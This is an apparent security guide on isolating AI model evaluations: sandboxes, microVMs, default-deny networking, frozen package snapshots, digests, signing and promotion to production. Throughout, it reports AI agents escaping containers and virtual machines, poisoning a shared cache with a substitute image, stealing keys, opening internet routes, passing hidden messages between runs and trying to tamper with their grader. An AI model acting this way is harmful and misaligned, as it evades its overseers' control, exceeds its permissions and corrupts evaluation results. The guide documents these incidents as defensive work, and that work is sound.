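Hugging Face's own labels have the same weakness. Among the popular pickle files that Qin and colleagues studied, 8,859 had a scan result. The scan had labelled 21 of them unsafe, but the researchers inspected all 21 and judged them harmless. Another 2,998, about a third of the scanned files, had a caution label, and users will probably learn to ignore a warning that common.

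Qin and colleagues try to reduce false alarms with DITTO, a scanner that traces how a file would use each suspicious function, then uses a language model to classify whether that use looks like normal loading. In a test, DITTO found all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged an average of seven of the 959 legitimate ones (about 0.7%). PickleScan wrongly flagged 28.7% of the legitimate files it could read.

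But DITTO's results depend on the language model it uses. With the small model GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. The researchers also assembled the test set themselves, so the tool may do worse on other files. Even if its false-alarm rate stayed at 0.7%, a sample like Ali and Case's, with eight malicious models in 10,000, would produce about 70 false alarms. A person could check that many, but perhaps not 557.

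Scanners cover formats other than pickle less well. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested Hugging Face's scanners on attacks that used files from Keras and Skops, two other Python tools for saving models. PickleScan labelled every attack "not a pickle", including one that was a malicious pickle, and the general malware scanner ClamAV reported no problems. A scanner from the company Protect AI caught an attack that the others missed, but it also flagged harmless Keras models that used an ordinary feature for custom calculations. Hugging Face displays the most severe label that any of its scanners gives, so it misses fewer attacks but also displays every scanner's false alarms.

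Restricted loaders have the best record against known attacks, but they do not stop every attack either. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports bypassing PyTorch's restricted loader, although Qin and colleagues wrote three months later that nobody had found a way to misuse the loader's approved list. It therefore makes sense to keep the restricted loader on and still open unfamiliar models in a sandbox without credentials or network access.

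If the loader blocks a legitimate model, a team can load it once in the same sandbox, save its weights as Safetensors, and then delete the sandbox. The team should still check the new file before anyone uses it elsewhere, because malicious code in the original could have tampered with the conversion. If the model needs custom code, someone also has to read that code and pin the exact version the team will run.

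## How can an evaluation be cut off from the internet and from other systems?

A sandbox that can safely open an unfamiliar model file is also the starting point for testing an agent. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* recommends treating an agent the way a security engineer treats any untrusted code. But unlike a malicious file, which can do only what its author wrote into it, an agent can spend hours looking for a way out and try a new approach whenever one fails.

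CrowdStrike, a security company that advised OpenAI on the July incident, defines "escape" to include breaking out of a sandbox, sending data to an outside computer, publishing a package or a proposed code change, and moving to other machines on the network. By that definition, AISI's agents escaped in July, although none broke out of the virtual machines they ran in. An evaluation therefore needs separate controls on the computer that runs the agent's code, on the network around it, and on the cloud account that contains both.

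### Containers and gVisor

In an ordinary container, the host's kernel gives a group of programs its own view of files, processes and network connections. This isolates them from other programs on the host unless the kernel has an exploitable flaw or the container has too many privileges. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends removing the container's administrative privileges, making its file system read-only, running the agent as an ordinary user, and limiting the agent's system calls, which are requests to the kernel to do things such as open a file. Docker, the best-known container software, blocks about 44 of the more than 300 Linux system calls by default. The host's kernel still handles the rest, so even a well-configured container leaves the agent a lot of shared software to attack.

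AISI built a benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, to measure how well models can escape from containers. Its 18 scenarios cover weaknesses in the kernel, in the software that runs containers and in the software that manages groups of them. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, models frequently escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes, such as access to the host's own container service. The largest models also had some success with attacks that took several steps. No model solved the hardest scenarios, which AISI thinks would take an experienced professional one or two hours. Success rates rose with the amount of reasoning AISI allowed, so a model that fails to escape in a short test may succeed if it can reason for longer.

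During development, one model also found a way out of its container that the benchmark's designers had not intended. AISI had put every container inside a hardened virtual machine, so an escape led only to that machine. Containers are still convenient for packaging tests, but they need a stronger barrier around them when the agent has hacking skills.

gVisor adds a layer between the container and the kernel. It intercepts system calls and handles most of them itself. Code that could exploit a flaw in the host's kernel would first have to get through gVisor, and would then have only limited access to the kernel. gVisor can have flaws of its own, though, and it does not stop an agent from misusing a network connection that the testers have provided.

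gVisor also slows some work down. Anthropic estimates that pure calculation runs at about full speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files can be 10 to 200 times slower. Agents that build large programs open and close files a lot, so gVisor could lower their scores if the test has a time limit.

Anthropic uses gVisor for code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service, with a new file system for every session. Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that gVisor and its virtual machine software have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a proxy it wrote itself. This is useful evidence from products with many users, but an evaluation is harder to contain because a capable model may spend its whole run attacking the sandbox.

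### Virtual machines, large and small

An agent that exploits a flaw in a virtual machine's own kernel controls the virtual machine but not the host. To reach the host, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), in the devices the hypervisor simulates, or in the part of the host's kernel that supports the hypervisor.

A virtual machine may not be much of an obstacle to a skilled model. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a researcher at the security company describes asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine on a Linux computer running QEMU, a widely used general-purpose hypervisor. Trail of Bits counts three escapes, although the first attempt, which used a recently published kernel flaw, crashed the computer before the model got out.

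The researcher then installed every available update. The model escaped through flaws that developers had already fixed, because the fixes had not reached that version of Linux. Next, the researcher rebuilt QEMU from its latest source code with only the necessary features. The model worked for about 12 hours and escaped again by combining three previously unknown flaws with one that had a fix.

The set-up helped the model somewhat. The model ran outside the virtual machine and sent commands into it, so it survived each crash, and the researcher restarted the computer by hand. At a company that runs thousands of evaluations, repeated crashes of the same host would probably attract attention. But the last escape shows that installing the available updates is no longer enough to prevent escapes.

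Firecracker, a hypervisor for small virtual machines (microVMs), did better. It leaves out most simulated devices, so an attacker has less to exploit. GPT-5.6-Cyber crashed the host through kernel flaws that all had fixes available, but it did not escape the virtual machine. Trail of Bits thinks the model might have escaped with more time. One trial on one computer can't establish that Firecracker is safe, but it is a good reason to prefer Firecracker to a general-purpose hypervisor. A crash can also disrupt any other runs on the same host, so operators still have to update the host's kernel quickly.

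Firecracker can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than five megabytes of memory, according to Anthropic. A developer can therefore give each run a new virtual machine and destroy it afterwards. Kata Containers, another open-source project, puts each group of containers in Kubernetes in its own small virtual machine. Kata can use several hypervisors, including Firecracker and QEMU, so a tester cannot judge how strong the isolation is from the name alone.

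Small virtual machines also remove a common reason for configuration mistakes. Some tasks require an agent to build and start containers. A tester may allow this by giving the sandbox access to the host's container service, which is one of the errors in AISI's benchmark. The University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai* describes a microVM with its own container service, where the agent can start as many containers as it needs without access to those on the host.

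Virtual machines make monitoring harder because security software on the host cannot inspect what happens inside them. Business customers raised this concern about Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Where the controlling program runs

Some program has to carry commands from the model to the sandbox. If that program runs inside the sandbox, as in the layouts that Anthropic's guide describes, the sandbox needs an outbound connection to the model. AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect receives the model's request to run a command, sends the command into the sandbox and collects the result. The sandbox then needs no outbound connection to the model, so the testers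 can remove the network completely if the task does not need it.

This makes the controlling program a target. It reads whatever the sandbox returns, and AISI is considering how to defend against agents that use those results to attack Inspect. Testers can also expose the controlling machine by mistake. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect documentation, explains that a tool's own code runs in the main evaluation process, and that only the work the tool sends to the sandbox runs inside it. A custom tool that didn't send the agent's commands to the sandbox could run them on the controlling machine. That machine therefore needs isolation too, and should hold only what the current evaluation requires.

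### Refusing traffic by default

A default-deny rule blocks all traffic except to approved destinations. This is safer than blocking a list of forbidden destinations, which fails if the list omits even one. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, considers a default-deny rule mandatory for agents.

The strictest way to isolate an evaluation is to give its virtual machine no network connection. Anthropic's guide describes how a Firecracker virtual machine can still communicate through a virtual socket, which is a direct channel to the host. In this design, a proxy on the host checks each request and forwards those it permits. In a cloud account, testers can do something similar by placing the machines on a private network without an internet gateway and allowing connections only to the proxy.

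The rule has to cover every kind of traffic. Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents, includes both versions of the internet protocol (IPv4 and IPv6), name lookups, and traffic to neighbouring machines and management networks. If a firewall blocks IPv4 but leaves IPv6 open, an agent can still connect over IPv6.

Testers can easily forget about name lookups, which an agent could use to send information out even if the firewall refused every other connection. To find a website's address, a computer sends a query to a name server, which may pass it on to a server that the website's owner controls. The agent could put data in that query. To prevent this, testers can give the sandbox no name server and let the proxy look up the approved names.

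Cloud metadata services, which gave intruders at Hugging Face credentials for its machines, also need their own rule. Machines contact them at an address inside the cloud platform, so the requests never cross the firewall at the edge of the network. On Amazon's cloud, even the standard firewall rules attached to a machine do not filter requests to the metadata service or to Amazon's name server. The operator has to turn the metadata service off or block it on the host. Giving the machine's cloud identity almost no permissions also helps, because an agent that gets past the block then gains very little.

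### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

An agent that gains root access to the machine it is attacking can change any network rules set on that machine. NVIDIA recommends operating-system controls because they apply to every program in the sandbox, however it starts. These controls are better than rules inside the agent's own software, but they do not help once the agent controls the operating system.

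Anthropic describes six isolation mechanisms in the original design of Claude Cowork's virtual machine. It expects only the two that operate outside the machine's kernel to keep working if an agent gains root access. The July incident supports this reasoning, since OpenAI's outbound controls held against an agent with root access on its virtual machine.

Straiker goes further and recommends a network control point with its own administrators, separate from those of the machines that run the test. It would keep firewalls on those machines as an extra obstacle but not rely on them. This works only if the administrators' accounts are separate too, because an agent that stole one password for both systems could switch off the firewall from outside.

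### What an approved destination allows

Anthropic learned from Claude Cowork that approving a destination can allow much more than administrators intend. Cowork's proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in a user's folder could contain instructions for Claude to upload the user's other files to that API with the attacker's key. Because the API was an approved destination, the proxy let the files through to the attacker's account.

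Anthropic concluded that putting a site on an approved list lets the agent use every function the site offers. It now runs a second proxy that rejects requests to Anthropic's API unless they carry the session's own token. This should stop an agent that a malicious file has tricked, but because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, it may not stop an agent that has taken over the machine.

The most dangerous sites to approve for an evaluation are those that fetch pages for their visitors. OpenAI's agents sent requests through two public services, one for testing web traffic and one that takes screenshots of websites. If either were on the approved list, an agent could use it to reach much of the internet indirectly. Testers should check what an agent could make each site do, and approve particular kinds of request instead of whole sites.

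Anthropic warns that a hostile program inside the sandbox may also be able to use encrypted traffic to reach a site that is not on the approved list, because a simple proxy checks a site name that the program itself supplies. A stricter proxy decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. But this requires more complicated software at the boundary, and Anthropic's experience suggests that such custom components fail before well-tested ones do. For the riskiest tests, it is simpler to approve no outside destinations.

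*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that cybersecurity experts think air-gapped environments, which have no connection to other networks, may become essential for the models most capable of hacking. An air gap would have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face. However, the model usually runs on servers outside the sandbox, and these would have to be inside the air-gapped environment too. Most testers will probably settle for a sandbox whose only connection is the command channel from the controlling program, which removes the internet route but leaves the controlling program exposed.

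### Separate accounts and clusters

A company's cloud account contains machines, storage and the permissions to manage them. By default, an administrator of one account has no rights in another. If evaluations have their own account, even an agent that gains full control of that account can't use those rights to change production systems.

On July 19, agents that had become administrators of a research cluster at OpenAI obtained more cloud credentials. They used these credentials to create public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. OpenAI said this potentially exposed a small part of its research infrastructure to the internet.

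An account's own settings could not have prevented this reliably, because an administrator can change them. The large cloud platforms let a company set rules above the account level that the account's administrators cannot override. Such a rule forbidding internet gateways and public load balancers would still apply after an agent took over the account.

Private links, which connect two internal networks without using the public internet, can undo the separation. A company may add one so that tests can read a dataset or save results, but its traffic may bypass the firewall on the internet connection. A link from evaluation to production therefore needs the same scrutiny as an internet connection, and it is safest to have none. The files that tests need can go through a separate, checked transfer.

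Clusters also need dividing, since credentials from one machine gave access far beyond it at both Hugging Face and Paperspace. A hacking test should not share a cluster with ordinary research, because a mistake in a low-risk task could provide a way around the test's stricter rules.

When Anthropic disclosed its incidents, it said it already ran its hacking tests on dedicated infrastructure without access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. This limited the danger to Anthropic but could not protect the organisations that Claude broke into, because the infrastructure had an open internet connection.

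### Why the layers must fail independently

Suppose an agent has to defeat two controls to get out, and each fails in 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, both controls fail in 0.01% of runs. If a single flaw defeats both, they can fail together in up to 1% of runs, and at 1% the second control adds no protection.

Most pairs of controls will be somewhere in between. The figures in the table are invented. They assume that each control still fails in 1% of runs overall, but that some of those failures come from a flaw that defeats every control at once.

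| Share of each control's failures caused by the common flaw | Two controls both fail | Three controls all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

If a flaw shared by two controls accounts for a tenth of their failures, they fail together about 11 times as often as independent controls would. Adding a third control with the same flaw makes almost no difference, so removing the flaw would reduce the risk far more.

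Two controls can fail together because they share a technical flaw. A container and a firewall on the same host depend on the same kernel, so one kernel flaw may defeat both, while a firewall on another machine would probably keep working. People can also cause both controls to fail, for example if one administrator manages both or if one misunderstanding leads two teams to leave a connection open.

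Multiplying the failure rates works only if the agent has to get through both controls. Suppose the agent has another route out, through a single proxy that fails in 1% of runs. It can use either route, so the total risk is about 1.01%, nearly all of it from the proxy. OpenAI was in this position on July 9, when its outbound controls worked but there was a way around them through Artifactory.

Small risks also accumulate. If each run has a 0.01% chance of an escape, the chance of at least one in 1,000 runs is about 9.5%. The risk is higher when agents can save their progress. OpenAI's own agents got past one control at a time over several weeks, and left notes and stolen keys that later runs could use, although OpenAI argues that independent controls force a group of agents to get past all of them simultaneously. The protection from separate controls multiplies only if testers restore them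 between attempts, which is a strong argument for giving every run a new environment with nothing left over from the last one.

Testers can check whether a layer of isolation still works when the one inside it has failed. They can give a trusted tester, or a closely supervised model, root access to a virtual machine and see whether the firewall holds. They can then grant administrator rights over the whole cluster and see whether the tester can create a connection to the internet. Nobody can accurately measure a 1% failure rate for an attack that has not been invented yet, but these tests are useful even if nobody knows how an agent would defeat the inner layer.

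### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI's plan for its research infrastructure is the most detailed redesign any of the affected developers has described. It assumes that an agent may take over a run, a supporting service or a whole machine. The company put emergency measures in place on July 20 and set out a longer programme in August.

| Measure | Status in OpenAI's August report | Evidence for this type of control |
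|---|---|---|
| A small virtual machine for every research container | Required since July 20 | Firecracker held in Trail of Bits' trial, but OpenAI does not name its product |
| No outbound traffic at all | Applied on July 20 as an initial measure | OpenAI's earlier outbound controls stopped an agent with root access |
| No private links between research containers and the web cache | Done on July 20 | None published |
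| No new public load balancers | Controls applied on July 20 | None published |
| A short list of approved destinations | Under way | Anthropic's list in Cowork let files out through an approved site |
| Two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster | Described as in place for high-risk work | None published |
| Safer supporting services | Artifactory removed, other services under way | None published |
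| Regular automated attacks on OpenAI's own defences | In development, after initial assessments | None published |

The evidence in the last column comes mostly from other systems or from before the redesign. OpenAI's security teams began assessing the new controls, but its August report includes no results. The emergency measures are concrete changes that anyone with access could verify. Much of the longer programme appears under the heading "Changes made", although OpenAI describes the work as still in progress.

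The plan does address the fault that mattered most in July. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another service (*transitive* access). The network rules must also withstand attacks on the workloads and services they govern. OpenAI wants even a cluster entirely under an agent's control to have few or no paths out.

As an exception, high-risk workloads may still use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages, and OpenAI may allow other workloads to make the same service fetch live pages. If both groups use the same servers, those servers have an internet connection, and a flaw could let a high-risk workload trigger a fetch. Artifactory failed this way, and agents had also reached the internet through OpenAI's web cache in May. A separate copy of the service for high-risk work, with stored pages and no internet connection, would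 avoid the problem. OpenAI does not say whether it has one.

### Official guidance

AISI's sandboxing protocol, which accompanies its toolkit, separates three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation limits which tools a model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from taking over the machine that runs the sandbox, and network isolation controls what it can contact. A test can be strict on one kind and permissive on another. The toolkit offers Docker containers for simple tests, Kubernetes for larger environments, and virtual machines through Proxmox for high-risk work. AISI has helped its American counterpart, METR and Apollo Research adopt parts of the toolkit.

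AISI's July incident happened even though its protocol included network isolation. The institute already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, so the weak point was the exception it made for this one. AISI now requires a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the changes AISI made after the incident.

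The institute has since published an Engineering Playbook for organisations that want to build similar systems. In its part on isolation, AISI again recommends matching containment to the risk. This is sensible if testers can judge the risk beforehand. However, OpenAI's first escape attempts came from agents doing office and science tasks, so a developer that reserves strong isolation for hacking tests may weakly isolate the kinds of tasks in which those attempts began. A better measure of risk is what the model could do if it tried, whatever its task.

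Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), advised organisations on July 24 to isolate agents, strictly control how systems interact, and use overlapping layers of security. On November 12 the Australian government published more specific guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*. It covers tests in which agents can run code or use networks and credentials, or in which testers have reduced a model's safeguards. The guidance asks organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, and warns them not to rely only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards.

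None of this is a binding standard for developers. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) says the institute wants to work with the industry to develop practices that could later inform formal technical standards, and that it does not seek to impose requirements.

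## How should files pass between evaluation and production stores?

On July 9, 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's hacking tests began trying to make Artifactory supply the agent's own container image under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, the benchmark related to ExploitGym. If OpenAI's system had used the substitute to start the machine the agent was supposed to break into, the agent would have controlled that machine. OpenAI confirmed that the agent got the substitute into Artifactory's cache but found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran it.

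Agents in related runs had put the substitute image in the account they were using on an outside storage platform. Because of a flaw now numbered CVE-2026-66384, Artifactory interpreted a single request in two ways. It fetched the image from the agents' repository but stored the copy under the trusted name, so the next system to request the CyberGym image could have received the substitute.

A file's name does not identify its contents, so whoever controls which file a name points to decides what everyone else receives. If OpenAI's system had requested the image by its content digest and checked the digest on arrival, it would have rejected the substitute, even with the flaw still in Artifactory.

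Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 5.3 out of 10. In July, JFrog had directed customers to version 7.161 of Artifactory, but early releases in that series also had the flaw, so some companies that upgraded promptly had to do so again. AI Analytics' *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) reports that on August 27 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have exploited and set a deadline of September 10 for fixing it. Those attackers may have been OpenAI's own agents.

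Artifactory has had other flaws of this type. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69106* (2026) describes one, scored 8.8, that let a user with few privileges poison cached package information. MITRE's *Potential package cache integrity issue in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) describes another from the same month, and GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-6915* (2024) describes one from two years earlier. A cache shared by parties who do not trust one another will probably keep having such flaws, so it is safer to stop sharing it than to rely on patches.

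### Frozen snapshots in place of a live proxy

It is safer to collect the files before the test starts. A fetching service outside the evaluation environment downloads the packages, models and datasets that the tests will need. It has internet access but accepts no requests from sandboxes. The testers scan the files, then freeze them into a snapshot, a fixed set with a list of the files' digests. Each run gets its own read-only copy, for example as a disk attached to its virtual machine, and the testers destroy the copy when the run ends.

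In the graph described earlier, the sandbox then has a file arrow to the snapshot but no request arrow to anything connected to the internet. A disk also has no user accounts, access tokens or plugins to attack. Even if an agent changed its copy, the change would not reach any other run.

The fetching service needs protection too, because it handles files from strangers. On July 13, agents made Artifactory cache a Ruby package they had written. Artifactory processed the package unsafely and ran their code, which let them steal its token-signing key. A fetching service should therefore only download and store files, and an isolated, disposable machine should open them.

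PyPI (2025) reports more than 3.9 million new files that year, so most testers will copy only a selection into the snapshot. They can start with the benchmark's build files and the packages that agents installed in earlier runs. A person should approve additions, because if the service automatically added whatever agents requested, an agent could publish a package elsewhere and have the service bring it in, or pass messages through the requests themselves.

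The main disadvantage of a snapshot is that an agent can't install anything the testers did not foresee. This may lower its score and make an escape attempt more likely. The agents that first misused Artifactory in May were looking for files that their tasks required but their environment lacked. Before a test begins, the testers should therefore run a known solution to each task using only the snapshot. Where no solution is known, they can at least check that the program under attack builds and starts.

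A snapshot can also apply a waiting period like the one that would have stopped the malicious LiteLLM releases. PyPI handled 66% of malware reports within four hours, 92% within a day, and the slowest in four days. Leaving out anything published in the previous week should therefore avoid most malware reported within two or three days of release.

OpenAI's August report does not describe how high-risk runs get packages now that Artifactory is gone, so it is unclear whether the company uses snapshots like these.

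### Getting results out

A run has to deliver its results without creating something that another run can read. It can send the results through a write-only channel to a store whose contents it can't read, list or overwrite. The store should assign each file's name. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, agents wrote messages in directory names, so blocking file uploads alone would not have stopped the messages. On July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

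It is simpler still to let the controlling program, which runs outside the sandbox, collect the results when the run ends. The agent then needs no connection to the results store.

Any program that opens the results is opening untrusted files. OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to insert malicious code into the container that graded them. Results should therefore be in formats that hold only data, such as plain text and numbers. If the agent's answer is a program, the grader should run it in a new sandbox, and production systems should never load it.

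The rule is that no other run or production system may read anything a run writes, including caches and logs. Training a model on its earlier runs can get around this rule by carrying what happened in them into the new weights. The research model behind most of the July intrusion had trained while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI says training reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made it more evident to the model that it could use Artifactory this way. Deleting the files would not have undone that, so developers also need to check what happened in a run before they train on it.

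### Digests and pinned versions

The most common kind of digest, SHA-256, is a 256-bit number, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. A program that has the correct digest can therefore compute the digest of the file it receives and reject the file if the two don't match.

The recipient has to check the file's digest itself, because an agent that controls the proxy can make the proxy report a match. The expected digest must also be kept where an attacker who can change the file cannot change the digest too. A digest published next to a download on the same server can reveal transmission errors, but not tampering by an intruder on that server.

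Version pinning means requesting one exact version instead of the latest. This prevents unexpected changes from new releases, but a version number does not prove that the files are unchanged. A lock file, which lists every package a program needs, can record a digest for each one. Python's standard installer, pip, has a mode that rejects packages whose digests do not match. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends this mode even for installing the tool that checks model signatures.

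A digest in a lock file shows that a file's bytes have not changed since somebody recorded the digest, but "it can't tell you whether they were ever the right bytes" (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*).

### Signatures

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular private key approved a particular digest. Its value depends on whose key it is and what they did before signing. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) compares Linux distributions with programming-language registries. Debian and Fedora build packages on their own machines from source code that vetted packagers upload, then sign the result. A language registry accepts files from anyone with an account, so its signature shows only that the download matches the upload. This protects against a tampered mirror, but a release published with a stolen token gets the same signature as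 a genuine one.

Sigstore, an open-source signing system, lets publishers sign files without having to guard a key for years. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes it, a publisher logs in with an existing identity, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file. A public log records the signature, and publishers can search it for signatures that others made in their name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool that signs AI models this way.

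The log does not record how a file reached the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out that a signed file uploaded to two registries has identical signatures in both. A production system therefore cannot tell from the publisher's signature whether a model went through the company's own checks. The company needs to add its own signature once the checks are complete.

Signing systems can have flaws too. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a Sigstore vulnerability that could turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

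Models need a single signature that covers many files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a specification for such signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The publisher lists every file with its digest and signs the whole list, which can include weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces for the model). Anyone with the publisher's public key or certificate can then check all the files together. A publisher can use keys it already manages or sign through Sigstore.

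Signing only some of a release's files leaves the others open to attack. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that deployments commonly sign only part of a release, such as the weights, and often change templates and configuration files afterwards. The attack it studies uses those unsigned files. Signing the entire release and verifying the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack, but few open model hubs do this. A signature on the weights alone would not have covered the Python code or the chat template of the credential-stealing model found in November 2026.

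Even a signature over every file only shows that the files haven't changed since they were signed. The person who created that malicious model could have produced a valid signature for all of it.

### Build provenance and the TanStack attack

A provenance record states which source code, build system and settings produced a file. SLSA is an industry specification that grades such records. Its Build track has three levels above zero. At level 1 a record exists, but anyone could forge it. At level 2 a hosted build platform creates and signs the record, which protects the file from changes after the build. Level 3 also requires the platform to keep builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing key away from the code being built.

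The May 2026 attack on TanStack shows why the difference between levels 2 and 3 matters. As SLSA (2026) explains, TanStack ran code from strangers' proposed changes in a process that shared a cache with its release process. The attackers used a proposed change to put malicious files in that cache. When the release process loaded them, the attackers' code took that process's login token and published malicious packages. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the AI company Mistral's name.

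The packages' provenance was valid and accurate, because the attackers' code had run in TanStack's own release process. As in OpenAI's Artifactory, the underlying fault was that a less trusted party could write to a cache that a more trusted party read from.

SLSA's maintainers say the provenance record that npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, creates automatically reaches only level 2, although some reports said the packages had level 3 provenance. They argue that a true level 3 platform would have stopped the attack. They have an interest in that conclusion, but the specification does forbid one build from poisoning another's cache. They also concede that checking for the expected builder would not have helped, because the packages came from that builder. Checking whether the build had succeeded would have helped, since both processes that published malicious packages ended in failure.

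A package built faithfully from malicious source code can still reach SLSA Level 3, because SLSA does not assess whether code is well written or whether its author is malicious. A package's level also does not cover the other packages it depends on. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) likewise warns against automatically treating signed provenance as proof that a system is safe.

An independent party can also build the same source on separate machines and compare the results. If the files are identical, an attack on one build platform probably did not alter them. Liu and Tsai (2026) report in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that more than 96% of Debian's packages for one common type of processor can be reproduced exactly this way.

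### Signed weights and compressed copies

Models are harder to reproduce. People who run models on their own computers often use a quantised version, a smaller copy that stores each weight with fewer bits. Someone other than the original developer usually makes this copy, so the developer's signature does not cover it.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for such copies. None of the 198 that contained suitable files recorded enough about the build environment for an outsider to recreate the file and attribute any difference to tampering. The original weights and other inputs seemed available for 148 of the 198, so the usual obstacle was missing information about the conversion.

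In a trial on four repositories with unusually good documentation, the published description was enough to recreate only one of eight files. Liu and Tsai then supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and a list of how the publisher had compressed each part of the model, and recreated seven of the eight exactly on a standard Intel-type processor. In their tests, the same compiler setting also made two types of computer produce identical files with almost no loss of quality, so publishers could fix much of the problem with little effort.

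A signature from the person who made the quantised copy would show who made it, but not that it came from the original weights. Someone who had inserted a backdoor could also sign the copy.

Recreating only a sample of the model would not give much assurance either. One model in the trial had 335 blocks of weights. If an attacker had altered one block, a checker choosing blocks at random would have to recreate 319 to have a 95% chance of finding the altered one. A company that needs a quantised model should therefore quantise the developer's signed weights itself.

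### Adoption by 2026

In late 2024, PyPI began accepting signed attestations, which are statements about a file's origin. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) says that most projects already using trusted publishing would not need to change anything. Trusted publishing replaces a project's long-lived upload key with a short-lived one issued to its release process. According to PyPI, more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025, but only 17% of that year's uploads had an attestation.

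A company that rejected every package without an attestation would therefore lose most of the packages it needs. It can instead look for changes in whether a project provides attestations. Python's newer lock files can record a package's attestation data, and snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that users would then notice if a project that normally has attestations published a release without one.

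Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it says it was the first major model hub to offer signing. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but still calls the feature experimental. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes three stages of adoption: protecting individual models, tracking how models derive from one another, and automatically checking signed statements against a company's policies. NVIDIA's and IBM's signatures belong to the first stage.

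OpenSSF wants hubs to sign each model on upload, using the identity of the account that uploaded it. This would probably spread signing much faster than asking every publisher to learn a new tool. But the fake Privacy Filter would still have had a valid signature, from the account Open-OSS, and users would have had to notice that the account was not OpenAI's.

### One model from hub to production

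Suppose a company wants to test an open model from Hugging Face and, if it does well, use it in a product. The company can check the file at each step.

| Step | Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | A person records the owner, the repository and the exact commit | Look-alikes and abandoned names that somebody else has registered |
| Download | The fetching service verifies the publisher's signature over all the files, if there is one | Files changed after the publisher signed them |
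| Inspect | A disposable machine scans the files and rejects pickle, and a person reads any custom code | Code that would attack the machine loading the model |
| Convert | An isolated builder makes any quantised copy and signs a record of how it did so | A copy that does not come from the inspected weights |
| Freeze | The company signs a list of the files' digests with its own key | Later changes in the company's own stores |
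| Test | The host machine recomputes the digests before the run starts | A substitute under a trusted name, as in OpenAI's cache |
| Promote | A separate service copies the frozen files to production after a person approves the results for those digests | Versions that nobody tested |
| Deploy | The production cluster checks the digests and the company's signature | Files that bypassed promotion |

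Conversion comes before testing because a quantised model can behave differently from the original. If the company converted the model afterwards, it would deploy a file that nobody had tested.

The promotion service takes the model from the frozen store, never from the evaluation environment. Only the test results leave that environment, and a person reads them before approving the model. An agent that corrupts its own copy of the weights therefore can't get that copy into production. It could still affect the decision by falsifying the results, so the grader needs to run where the agent can't access it.

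Promotion should only move files from the frozen store to the production store. The service needs permission to read the frozen store and write to the production store, while evaluation runs need no access to either. The two stores should be on separate servers. If they were folders with different permissions on one Artifactory server, an agent that became an administrator, as agents did in June, could write to both.

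Sometimes a test produces a new model, for example when the agent's task is to train one. The company should treat that model as an untrusted upload and start again at the inspection step. If the company needs the model in production, it is safer to review the training code and data and repeat the training elsewhere.

The final check can cover more than security. In a worked example from *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026), a model and everything it needs cross an air gap as one signed file. The cluster reads the accompanying inventory and rejects the model because of its licence, even though the signature is valid. The same mechanism could reject a model that has no approved test result.

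These checks also have to continue after deployment. OpenSSF recommends verifying a model's signature when it arrives at a hub, when a team selects it for an application and when another team builds a new model from it. But only testing the model could reveal that somebody had trained it to misbehave on a particular input, and the test might miss that input.

### Stores that no test should reach

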